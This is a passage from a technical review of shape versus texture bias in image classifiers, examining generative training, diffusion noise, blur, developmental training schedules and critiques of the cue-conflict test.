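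None of these models was trained on ImageNet alone. Imagen's training data included around 860 million image-text pairs, more than 600 times the number of images in ImageNet. We therefore cannot infer from its high shape bias how a generative objective would affect a model trained only on ImageNet.

The scoring method may also favour shape. Suppose noise has hidden the position of some fine black and white stripes, so that each pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). Reconstructing every pixel as grey (0.5) gives a squared error of 0.25. Drawing definite stripes gives an error of 0 or 1 at each pixel, or 0.5 on average. The best reconstruction is therefore plain grey, and a prompt that names the right texture helps little because it doesn't reveal where the stripes are. This fits Jaini and colleagues' observation that the reconstructions usually contained little texture. A diffusion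 model could therefore have learned a great deal about the texture of fur and still classify mainly by larger structures.

### Adding diffusion noise to an ordinary classifier

Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise was important, and tested this by training an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet labels with the same kind of noise. Each training picture became

noisy picture = a × picture + √(1 − a²) × noise

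where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a² is a random number between 0 and 1. When a² is 0.5, black and white are 0.71 apart and the noise also has a standard deviation of 0.71. In half of the training pictures, the noise is therefore larger than the whole difference between black and white.

Like simple Gaussian noise, this hides fine detail more than outlines. In a typical photograph, a pattern's power falls roughly with the square of its frequency (the number of times it repeats across the image), while the noise is equally strong at all frequencies. A pattern eight times finer than another therefore has about 64 times less power relative to the noise.

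| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on 17 sets of altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 56% |
| Noise in training | 57% | 57% |
| Noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% |

Training with noise, without a generative objective, raised shape bias by 36 points and left accuracy on altered pictures about the same. In Gavrikov and Keuper's tests, the noise-trained network had a shape bias of 51%, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs was nine points below the standard network's.

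The noise may not account for all 36 points, because the noise-trained network was trained for 300 passes through the data, compared with 90 for standard training. Longer training alone added seven points in Hermann and colleagues' augmentation experiments.

The further rise to 78% came from adding noise to the test images, and accuracy on altered pictures fell by 14 points. The noise made the texture in the cue-conflict images harder to detect, so this rise is weak evidence that the network had learned to prefer shape. Jaini and colleagues compare the 78% with the 62% that Hermann and colleagues reached by combining several augmentations. But Hermann and colleagues tested their network on images without added noise, so 62% should be compared with 57%. By that measure, diffusion noise did slightly worse than the combination of simple noise, blur, colour distortion and larger crops.

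### Blurring only the test images

Another possible explanation for Imagen's shape bias is its low resolution. Shrinking an image is a form of low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail and keeps larger structures. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, asked whether filtering alone could produce a score like Imagen's. They used already trained models and filtered only the test images, either by blurring them or by shrinking them to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging them again.

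Their main model was OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP trained on about two billion image-text pairs. The last column of the table gives error consistency with people, which measures how much a model's mistakes overlap with people's beyond chance.

| Classifier and test images | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, unfiltered | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
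| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 pixels | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |

Blurring raised OpenCLIP's shape bias by 36 points, to the human average, and made its errors more humanlike than Imagen's. Shape bias rose with stronger filtering in almost every model that Wolff and colleagues tried. A ResNet-101 with standard ImageNet training reached a shape bias of about 80% when its test images were blurred, slightly more than the ResNet-50 that had been trained and tested on noisy images.

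The blur that worked best for OpenCLIP had a standard deviation σ of 2.5 pixels. A Gaussian blur reduces the contrast of a striped pattern that repeats every P pixels to

e^(−2π²σ² / P²)

of its original value. With σ = 2.5, a pattern that repeats every 7 pixels keeps only 8% of its contrast, while one that repeats every 56 pixels keeps 96%. The blur therefore almost erases a fine pattern such as fur but barely affects the broad outline of a cat.

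This shows that a high shape-bias score does not require generative training, but it does not show that the blurred networks rely more on shape than texture. Their weights are unchanged, so they would still classify sharp images by texture. Wolff and colleagues report the cue-conflict result only as a ratio, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from recognising more shapes and how much from recognising fewer textures.

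Wolff and colleagues argue that blurring the networks' images makes the comparison with people fairer. The optics of the eye and early visual processing also weaken fine detail, especially when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds, as in the human experiments. A blur of about 2.5 pixels approximates this loss fairly well. When they optimised a filter to make OpenCLIP's errors as similar as possible to people's, the result was also a low-pass filter. Some of the gap between people and networks may therefore arise because the networks received more detail. That would not explain why networks follow texture when they can detect it, and Wolff and colleagues did not test whether the same filters match people who look for longer.

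Sensitivity to fine detail is also different from texture bias, since a network can tolerate blur and still prefer texture when the image is sharp, or prefer shape and still depend on fairly fine detail. Across the 48 ResNet-50 models that Gavrikov and Keuper compared, those that handled low-pass filtered photographs better tended to have a higher shape bias (a correlation of 0.66), with clear exceptions. The standard network kept 63% of its usual accuracy on filtered photographs and had a shape bias of 21%, while the network trained on repainted photographs kept only 56% but had a shape bias of 81%.

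### Whether noise and low resolution explain all three models

Imagen's results fit the low-resolution explanation well. Jaini and colleagues found that it recognised blurred pictures about as well as people did, but was much worse than people at recognising pictures that contained only fine detail. Running Imagen at a higher resolution would test the explanation directly, but Clark and Jaini could not get useful classifications that way. Imagen produces a 64 by 64 pixel picture and then enlarges it with two further models. The first of these classified only 16.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, because it relies mostly on the small picture it is enlarging and hardly on the prompt.

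The shape bias of Stable Diffusion and Parti is harder to explain by resolution. Their inputs were 512 and 256 pixels wide, so resizing the 224-pixel test images did not remove detail. Both also did better than Imagen on pictures with only fine detail. When Clark and Jaini shrank ImageNet photographs to 64 by 64 pixels, Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 34.6%. This suggests that the model uses fine detail, though its accuracy may also have fallen because it was trained only on high-resolution pictures.

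Diffusion noise could still explain Stable Diffusion's score, but not Parti's, because Parti doesn't use any. Parti is therefore the best evidence among the three that generative training itself raises shape bias. But its 92% could also be due to its data, its size or its use of language, which all differ from those of ordinary classifiers, and it was only 12 points ahead of CLIP with one prompt. Both Parti and Stable Diffusion also compress images into codes before modelling them, which may discard some texture even at high resolution.

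Jaini and colleagues also tested CapPa, which generates captions from images and so predicts text instead of pixels. Its shape bias was higher than that of most ordinary classifiers but lower than that of the three text-to-image models. This could mean that learning to model images raises shape bias beyond what learning from text does, but CapPa also differs from the other models in its architecture and its training data of nine billion image-text pairs.

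### Changing only the generative share of training

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. They used joint energy-based models, in which a single network can learn both to classify images and to model how images look.

Write s(x, y) for the score that a classifier gives class y for an image x. When softmax turns these scores into probabilities, only the differences between them matter. If a network gives "cat" a score of 4 and "dog" a score of 2, the probability of "cat" is 88%, and it stays at 88% if both scores rise by 5. A joint energy-based model uses the overall level of the scores, which softmax ignores, to represent how probable the image is:

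p(y | x) = e^(s(x, y)) / Σ_k e^(s(x, k))

p(x) = Σ_k e^(s(x, k)) / Z

Here k runs over all classes, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to one. Raising both scores by 5 makes the image e⁵ (about 148) times as probable without changing its classification. The "energy" of an image and a class is the negative of their score, so low energy means a good match.

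Training combines two loss terms:

loss = (1 − α) × [−ln p(y | x)] + α × c × [−ln p(x)]

The first term is the standard classification loss. The second is low when the model gives real photographs a high probability. The mixing coefficient α sets how much of the training is generative, from 0 for ordinary classification to 1 for purely generative training. The factor c adjusts the second term during training so that both terms have a comparable influence on the weights.

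The second term is difficult to compute because Z covers every possible image, so the training program generates pictures from the network itself. It starts from a stored picture and changes it in 20 small, slightly random steps that make it more probable under the model. The program then adjusts the weights to raise the scores of real photographs and lower those of the generated pictures. A network that produces incoherent pictures learns to give them low probability.

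Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 networks on ImageNet, varying α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. All used the same 22-layer relative of ResNet. Shape bias rose steadily with the generative share and reached about 70% in the best networks that still had a classification term. These networks classify with ordinary softmax in a single pass, so the rise does not depend on reconstructing noisy images or comparing them pixel by pixel. This is the strongest evidence that a generative objective can itself raise shape bias.

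The objective may not be the only thing that changed. Chang Ortega and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 to the inputs to keep training stable, but they list this as a general setting and do not give the value for each α. If the more generative networks received more noise, it could explain some of the rise in shape bias, though 0.05 seems small next to the diffusion noise that raised the ResNet-50 to 57%. They also give the learning rate as a range, and they allowed the most generative networks up to five days of training instead of four. Hermann and colleagues found in their experiments that both learning rate and training length affected shape bias.

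To save computing time, Chang Ortega and colleagues also gave the networks compressed codes of the photographs instead of pixels. They made the codes with Stable Diffusion's pretrained autoencoder, a pair of networks that turns a picture into a shorter code and back again, and kept its weights fixed. Every network received the same codes, so the autoencoder alone cannot explain why shape bias rose with α. But it may have removed some texture for all of them, which could raise every score or make it easier for the generative term to have an effect.

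Two checks address this only partly. A classifier trained directly on pixels was about as accurate as the α = 0 network, but the comparison did not include shape bias. The autoencoder's codes without the additional training matched human behaviour less well than the mixed networks did. This suggests that the codes alone are not enough to produce the result, but leaves open whether the result would be the same without them.

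The network with α = 1 cannot help settle the question. Its loss contains only p(x), which depends on the sum over all classes, so swapping the scores for "cat" and "airplane" would leave the loss unchanged. The network therefore doesn't learn which score means "cat". Its classifications are essentially arbitrary, and Chang Ortega and colleagues treat its shape bias as unreliable.

They also used the procedure that generates images during training to make each cue-conflict test image more probable under the model. For networks with α of 0.3 or more, this weakened fine texture, preserved the larger structure and raised shape bias further. It made almost no difference for the α = 0 network. Generative training may therefore raise shape bias partly by making the network give less weight to fine texture, much as blur does. If so, the generative objective and the loss of fine detail would be parts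 of the same explanation.

### An experiment that could decide between them

Researchers still disagree about how much generative training raises shape bias when noise, resolution and data are the same. Training with noise and testing on blurred images can each raise shape bias a lot without generative training, but the energy-based models suggest that generative training also has its own effect. The published results do not show how large that effect is on sharp images without added noise.

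A model like Parti could help measure the effect of the generative objective because it needs no noise in training. Researchers could train one transformer on ImageNet to predict the image from its label and another to predict the label from the image, using the same crops and the same image codes, which would need to preserve fine texture. They could then train both again with diffusion-style noise, test all four on sharp and blurred cue-conflict images, and report shape and texture matches separately. If the generative model trained without noise matched many more shapes on sharp images than the classifier trained without noise, the objective would raise shape bias independently of noise and blur. If its advantage appeared only with noise or blur, the high scores of generative classifiers would mostly reflect the loss of fine detail.

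## Whether the order of training images matters

Some researchers think that poor early vision helps people learn to rely on shape. A newborn's acuity is about 20/400, so it must be 20 feet away to see detail that an adult can see from 400 feet. Acuity approaches the adult level within a year, as Jang and Tong report in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence* (2021). At three months, infants are also about 50 times less sensitive to contrast than adults, according to *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, and they see colour poorly. A baby looking at a cat probably sees a rough outline and hardly any fur, whereas a network trained on ImageNet is shown the fur in sharp detail and full colour from the first batch. If what a network learns first has lasting effects, training it on degraded images first might make it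 favour shape even after it moves on to sharp ones.

The idea comes partly from children born with cataracts, who after surgery have trouble judging how the features of a face are arranged. The usual explanation is that they missed a critical period for learning about faces. In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018) proposed instead that the cause is starting to see with acuity that is too high. They trained a CNN on faces and found that starting with blurred pictures gave it larger receptive fields and made it better at recognising faces across a range of resolutions.

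### Earlier experiments with blur

When Jang and Tong trained AlexNet to recognize objects in ImageNet photographs with less and less blur, the network lost its early tolerance of blur. It correctly classified 19.2% of heavily blurred photographs after the first stage, but only 0.37% after the next stage, which used half as much blur. Guessing would get about 0.1% right. By the end of training, the network was no better with blur than one trained only on sharp photographs. A network trained on faces in the same way kept its tolerance of blur, probably because it had almost mastered its task by the second stage, so later training changed it little. These experiments measured tolerance of blur, not shape bias, but they show that a network can lose what it learned from early blur.

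In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) measured shape bias in AlexNets trained for 60 passes on 16 broad ImageNet classes, with eight runs of each kind of training. Compared with training on sharp pictures, blurring every picture raised shape bias the most, followed by blurring a random half of each batch, then by going gradually from blurred to sharp. None of the networks came close to human shape bias. The schedules contained different amounts of blur, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of order, but it gives no sign that blur works better when it comes first. With 1,000 classes, blur had little effect on shape bias, though those networks could barely recognise either cue in the test images.

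Stronger blur throughout training can raise shape bias more. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight CNN architectures on mixtures of sharp and blurred photographs. A mixture that was 69% sharp raised shape bias only slightly. A mixture that used five blur levels equally often, from none to a standard deviation of 8 pixels, brought the average shape bias above 60%. Blurring images in this way is augmentation, and its effect does not depend on the order of the images.

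Removing colour as well as detail from early training images may make them more effective. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025), in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, trained a modified AlexNet on blurred grey photographs for 100 passes and then on sharp colour photographs for another 100. Across five runs, this network followed shape much more often than one trained on sharp colour photographs for all 200 passes. Its preference for shape disappeared when the researchers disabled the first-layer filters least sensitive to colour, which made up fewer than a quarter of the layer. Some features useful for shape evidently survived the second half of training. But the comparison network never trained on blurred or grey photographs, so the difference could come from the photographs themselves as well as from when they were shown.

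One robustness test shows how hard it is to separate the effect of image order from the effect of the amount of blur. Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with blur that decreased over time, while still showing some pictures at the earlier blur levels. Its average error on distorted pictures was 17.6%, compared with 18.0% when a constant 20% of the pictures were blurred. That gap is too small to mean much, because the same gradual schedule averaged 18.8% over three runs elsewhere in the paper. Training from sharp to blurred gave a much higher error of 36.0%, but it changed the amount of blur as well as the order, since 160 of the 200 passes used the strongest blur level, whereas 160 had used the sharpest level in the original schedule.

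### How the developmental visual diet works

Lu and colleagues combined acuity, contrast and colour in a training schedule they call the developmental visual diet. They collected measurements of each ability from birth to age 25 and fitted smooth curves to them. During training, the network has a simulated age, which rises by one, two or four months with each pass through the data. The program looks up the three abilities at that age and filters each picture to match.

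**Acuity** becomes Gaussian blur. For a picture w pixels wide and an acuity of x, the standard deviation of the blur is

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100 × x)

In a 224-pixel image, 20/600 acuity gives a blur of about 9 pixels, which removes about 98% of the contrast from a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels. The blur is only 0.9 pixels at 20/60 acuity and 0.3 pixels at normal adult acuity.

**Contrast sensitivity** becomes a threshold. A Fourier transform splits the picture into wave patterns of different widths and directions, and the program deletes every pattern whose strength is below

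threshold = β × P × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the strength of the strongest pattern in the picture, t is the age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity, which rises from near 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood. The constant β sets the threshold at birth, and λ controls how quickly it falls. With β = 0.0001, the threshold at birth removes every pattern weaker than a ten-thousandth of the strongest. When C reaches 1, the threshold is zero, so every pattern remains.

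**Colour sensitivity**, S, mixes the colour picture with a grey copy:

picture = (1 − S) × grey copy + S × colour picture

The picture is completely grey when S is 0 and has its full colour when S is 1.

Unlike blur, the contrast filter can keep strong fine patterns and remove weak broad ones. In most photographs, though, fine patterns are much weaker than broad ones, so the filter also removes a lot of fine detail. Lu and colleagues describe it as an approximation of infant vision. Versions with a gradual threshold, or with different sensitivity for fine and broad patterns, gave similar results.

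### Shape bias with and without the diet

Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of ageing speed, β and λ on the reduced version of ecoset and chose three. DVD-P favours accuracy, DVD-S favours shape, and DVD-B is a compromise between the two. They then trained ResNet-50 networks on the full ecoset for 300 passes with the same settings and tested them on sharp pictures.

| Training | Months per pass | Passes to reach age 25 | Shape bias | Top-1 accuracy |
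|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 34% | 63.0% |
| DVD-P | 4 | 75 | 70% | 65.0% |
| DVD-B | 2 | 150 | 83% | 58.7% |
| DVD-S | 1 | 300 | 90% | – |

DVD-P doubled shape bias and slightly raised accuracy. This is important evidence that a network can gain shape bias without losing accuracy, because many of the other methods that raised a ResNet-50's shape bias well above 50% made it worse at classifying ordinary photographs. DVD-B's shape bias was 13 points higher than DVD-P's, but its accuracy was 6.3 points lower.

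The ordinary network was a fairly demanding comparison because it had the same additional augmentation as the others, including random blur, greyscale and changes of brightness. The diet's effect was therefore in addition to any effect of the augmentation. Lu and colleagues avoided very small crops for all the networks because such crops often leave out an object's overall structure, so the diet might work less well with standard ImageNet cropping.

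Lu and colleagues used shape bias to pick the settings for the three versions, which may exaggerate the scores a little. They also report the median of separate scores for the 16 shape classes, whereas the usual score pools all the images, so small differences from other studies mean little.

A second test suggests that the diet's benefit is not limited to cue-conflict images. IllusionBench consists of scenes, such as a forest or a city, whose parts are arranged to form the shape of something else, such as a guitar. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, a ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred pictures in 14.3%, and a DVD-S network trained on ImageNet in 36.2%. The DVD-S network also named the scene less often, in 20% of the pictures instead of about 60%. These hidden shapes are easier to see without fine detail, so part of the gain may reflect a preference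 for coarse structure of any kind.

### Which of the three filters matters most

Lu and colleagues trained further networks on DVD-B's schedule with only some of its filters:

| Filters used | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Acuity | 41% |
| Acuity and colour | 44% |
| Contrast | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

The contrast filter alone produced 39 of the 51 points gained with all three filters, and the acuity filter alone produced 7. The small effect of acuity agrees with Yoshihara and colleagues' results for gradually decreasing blur. It also suggests that earlier studies found modest effects partly because they imitated only the blur in infant vision.

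Lu and colleagues' explanation is that strong wave patterns carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones, even broad ones, carry mostly texture. The faint pattern of a cat's fur would then disappear before the cat's outline. Wolff and colleagues list the diet among methods that train networks on low-pass filtered images. That description fits the acuity filter exactly but only partly fits the contrast filter, which selects patterns by strength.

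However, the filters differ in how long they last. Acuity improves mostly in the first year of life, which training covers in only six passes, at two months per pass. Contrast sensitivity matures more slowly, so its filter alters pictures for much more of the training. Lu and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for its larger effect. To compare the filters fairly, researchers would have to apply each for the same number of passes and remove a similar amount of detail. The comparison also can't show whether order matters, because every network in it went from poor vision to good.

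### How much depends on the order

To test whether order matters, Lu and colleagues randomly shuffled DVD-B's acuity, contrast and colour values in time and trained networks with the shuffled values. These networks were still trained on filtered images, but the poorest vision no longer came first. Comparing them with the chronological networks therefore shows the effect of order, while comparing them with ordinary networks shows the effect of the filtered images themselves.

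The supplementary curves, which average three runs, show that order has an effect. From a simulated age of 20 months, or about ten passes, the chronological networks had a consistently higher shape bias than the shuffled ones. In the middle and later parts of training, they also chose the shape more often and the texture less often, so the higher score did not come only from recognising fewer textures. The rise from 34% to about 85% combines the effects of content and order, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to development. The published figures do not allow a precise split because Lu and colleagues give no numerical scores for the shuffled networks.

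The shuffled networks relied more on texture than the chronological ones, as one would expect if early training has a lasting influence. Late in training, the chronological networks received nearly normal pictures, while the shuffled ones still received some that were heavily filtered. If recent pictures mattered most, the shuffled networks should have relied less on texture.

DVD-P is evidence for the same conclusion. It reaches age 25 after 75 passes, when the formulas remove almost nothing from the pictures. If it then trained on these nearly unfiltered pictures for the remaining 225 passes, as the schedule implies, its preference for shape lasted through three-quarters of the training. By contrast, the AlexNet lost its tolerance of blur in the next stage of training. The two results are compatible if a network can lose the ability to recognise heavily blurred pictures but keep a preference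 for the outlines it learned from them.

Shuffling may also make learning harder by introducing abrupt changes that ordinary augmentation does not. In the diet, all the pictures in one pass have the same simulated age, so shuffled training can jump from nearly newborn to adult vision between passes. Mixing all the ages within every batch would give the network the same pictures without these jumps. If networks trained that way matched the chronological ones, abrupt changes would explain the disadvantage of shuffling, and poor vision would not need to come first. Training in exactly the reverse order would test whether gradual change is enough in either direction.

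### Other datasets, networks and objectives

The diet raised shape bias on ecoset, its reduced version and ImageNet, and DVD-S came close to the human range on all three. The ImageNet result is the most relevant to the cause of texture bias, because it shows that a network can largely avoid the bias when trained on the usual photographs and 1,000 labels, including the dog breeds. DVD-B also substantially raised shape bias in eight other architectures: AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNet-V2, ResNet-18, ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50 and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16. The transformer results show that the benefit does not depend on convolution. It also appeared when Lu and colleagues trained networks with SimCLR and BYOL, so it does not require labels during the main training.

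Most of these scores come from a single training run. Chance is unlikely to explain a large rise that recurs across so many networks, but it could easily explain the three-point difference between acuity alone and acuity with colour. Repeated runs are most needed for the scores for the separate filters, since each combination was tested in only one run on one architecture.

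## Whether the cue-conflict score measures reliance on texture

Most of the evidence so far comes from the cue-conflict test. If its score doesn't reflect what networks use to classify photographs, some of the proposed causes may only explain how networks respond to 1,200 artificial images. A network may classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant without relying mainly on fur to recognise ordinary cats.

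A network could rely more on shape than on texture in photographs and still choose the texture class in the cue-conflict test. Suppose it adds up points for each class. In a photograph of a cat, the outline adds 3 points to "cat" and the fur adds 2, while the best rival class has 1. Style transfer then weakens the outline, which now adds only 1.5 points to "cat", and puts elephant skin on both the cat and the background, which adds 4 points to "elephant". The network classifies the image as "elephant". The test measures which cue determines the classification when the two conflict, and that depends partly on how strongly the image presents each one.

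### Problems with the images and the score

*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* point out that style transfer covers the background with texture. This gives a CNN that adds up local evidence more evidence for the texture's class. That may be why the networks' texture bias was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues used cut-out textures on a white background, even though the cut-outs lack the object's internal contours.

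The technique also defines texture by the responses of an ImageNet-trained CNN, so what it transfers may not be what people would call the texture. Hermann and colleagues calculated that people trying to name the texture in the original experiment were right only 14.2% of the time. When Kim and colleagues showed 22 people examples of each class beforehand and asked them for both cues, the participants named 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures. The difficulty evidently depends on the procedure, but people may follow shape in this test partly because they cannot tell what the texture is. The icons on the answer screen showed the outlines of objects, which may also have encouraged people to choose by shape.

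The cue-conflict score is a ratio, so damage to a network can raise it. Kim and colleagues gradually reduced the precision of the numbers stored in ResNets from 32 bits to 2. Shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose while accuracy on photographs fell. On Kim and colleagues' own test, the networks became worse at recognising both shape and texture.

The usual procedure also ignores most of a network's 1,000 outputs. Kim and colleagues found that with all outputs allowed, CNNs named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, compared with 20% and 30% under the usual restriction. However, the restriction does not explain the texture bias. When the baseline ResNet-50 named either the shape or the texture, it named the texture 82% of the time with all outputs allowed and 78% with the restriction.

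Finally, Wen and colleagues argue that resistance to texture does not prove that a network uses global shape, since the network could classify by something else, such as a short piece of contour.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a different question: how much accuracy does a network lose when one cue is weakened and nothing contradicts it? They took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday classes, and altered them in four ways:

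- **Global shape:** they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares, each about 75 pixels wide.
- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide. This also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels.
- **Texture:** they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. Faint detail such as fur smooths out, while strong edges stay sharp.
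- **Colour:** they turned the picture grey.

Twenty people and 12 models classified the pictures. Each person saw only one version of any given photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from a list of class names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the unaltered ones, for people and some of the models.

| Classifier | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
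|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost 20% of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture and 72% when the finer shuffle broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. With a newer training recipe, the same architecture lost 38% under the finer shuffle, so they attribute much of the dependence on local shape to training. They do not rule out a role for architecture, because EfficientNet and some other CNNs remained just as dependent on local shape despite modern training.

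The pattern also held across the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, where the ResNet-50 lost more from the finer shuffle than from the texture filter in 88% of classes. The exceptions included zebra, corn and stone wall. However, the network kept only 62% of its accuracy on average when the filter weakened texture, compared with 80% in the 16-class test. Texture may matter more when a network has to separate narrow classes. The 16-class test also used photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which probably made them easier to recognise with one cue weakened.

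### Whether the filters remove only what they name

The comparison between texture and local shape is fair only if the filters weaken both by a similar amount, and Burgert and colleagues' own measurements show that they do not. At nearly the same setting as in the experiment, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape. The finer shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Because the shuffle weakened shape much more than the bilateral filter weakened texture, the larger loss of accuracy does not show that the network depended more on shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filters reduce a cue without eliminating it.

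The shuffle left 100% of the texture by the same measurements, but this figure is too high. It is based on the amount of fine detail and the variation within 11-pixel windows, and any increase above the original counts as 100%. Shuffling can break up a tiger's long stripes without lowering either measure.

The shuffle also adds straight lines where the squares meet. To test their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied only these lines onto intact photographs:

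| ResNet-50, basic training | Lines only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 grid | 95% | 92% |
| 4 by 4 grid | 81% | 55% |
| 8 by 8 grid | 54% | 7% |

The lines cannot explain the whole loss, since the full shuffle always reduced accuracy more. But with the 8 by 8 grid, the lines reduced the network's accuracy more than twice as much as the texture filter did. The lines were not tested for the 6 by 6 grid, but their effect there is probably between their effects for the 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 grids.

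A different way of separating the cues gives the opposite result. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, made a shape version and a texture version of each picture without using a neural network. For the shape version, they spread colours along edges but not across them until little surface detail remained. For the texture version, they divided the picture into 32 cells and filled each with a randomly chosen piece of the same picture. A ResNet-101 classified 85% of the texture versions correctly but only 33% of the shape versions. For VGG-19, the figures were 77% and 23%.

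The irregular cells average about 40 pixels wide, close to the 37-pixel squares that left Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 with 28% of its accuracy. Scoring explains some of the difference in results, because Burgert and colleagues counted an answer only if its probability exceeded 50%. Counting the most probable class instead raises the figure only to 36%. The networks and pictures also differ, and randomly chosen pieces can show the same part of the object twice.

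How the picture is cut seems to affect accuracy a great deal. Across 43 models, Heinert and colleagues found an average accuracy of 85% with irregular cells, 69% with an 8 by 8 grid of squares and 34% with diamonds of about the same size as the squares. A method that measured only the loss of shape should give similar results for squares and diamonds. The low scores on shuffled pictures are therefore weak evidence that CNNs rely on local shape more than on texture. Burgert and colleagues' texture result is more reliable. They found that a ResNet-50 can still classify most everyday objects when about half of the fine surface detail is removed.

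That result is compatible with a texture bias. In the cat example, removing the fur leaves "cat" with 3 points against 1, and removing the outline leaves it with 2 against 1. The network is right both times, so a test that removes one cue at a time would show no dependence on either, even though one of them must determine the answer when they conflict.

The comparison with people also partly holds. When texture was weakened, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. The network was also more sensitive than people to every other change, so part of this gap may reflect a general difficulty with altered pictures. But the network's loss was three times as large as people's when local shape was broken up, and about ten times as large when texture was weakened.

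### Separate pictures of shape and texture

Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS, a test in which no picture contains conflicting cues. Its 6,000 pictures cover 20 classes, ten with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry. To make a shape picture, a program finds the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture picture, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them, so the outline never appears. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, far more than they recognised in the cue-conflict images.

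A network's shape score and texture score are averages over the two sets of pictures, using the rank-based scoring described earlier. Shape preference is the shape score divided by the sum of the two scores.

Kim and colleagues tested 32 ResNet-50s: a baseline trained with random crops and 31 networks whose training differed from the baseline's in some way. The baseline had the texture preference of 0.49 mentioned earlier, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The table shows shape preferences for some of the networks, calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix. Those scores give the baseline a texture preference of 0.50 rather than 0.49.

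| ResNet-50 | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape score | Texture score | Shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% |
| AugMix | 32% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 58% |
| DeepAugment | 36% | 0.71 | 0.52 | 57% |
| Ordinary and repainted photographs | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 59% |
| SimCLR v2 | 25% | 0.59 | 0.43 | 58% |
| A1 recipe | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 | 55% |
| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46% |

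The baseline's even balance means that the network recognises drawings of hourglasses about as well as patches of strawberry. It could still follow texture when the two cues conflict. The balance also depends on which classes the test includes and how clear the pictures are, so a balance of 0.49 does not contradict a cue-conflict score of 0.77.

The test is more informative about the effects of training. AugMix, DeepAugment and training on repainted photographs raised the shape score considerably but lowered the texture score only a little. This supports the view that making surface detail less reliable leads a network to learn more about shape. SimCLR v2's higher shape preference comes mostly from recognising textures less well. If its shape score had stayed at the baseline's 0.56, its preference would still have risen to about 57%. The old test showed a similar pattern for several label-free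 objectives, most clearly rotation prediction.

The clearest disagreement is over adversarial training, which produced the highest cue-conflict score in the table but made the network worse at recognising both shapes and textures. Recipes that mix photographs together, such as A1, as a group shifted networks towards texture on the cue-conflict images but towards shape on REFINED-BIAS.

Some architectures also rank differently on the two tests. AlexNet scores higher than VGG-16 on the cue-conflict test but lower on REFINED-BIAS, where its shape preference is 39% and VGG-16's is 45%. Among 14 CNNs trained with random crops, those with larger receptive fields had higher shape scores, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This fits the argument that small receptive fields favour local detail, but the correlation depends partly on the BagNets, and networks with larger receptive fields also tend to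 be deeper.

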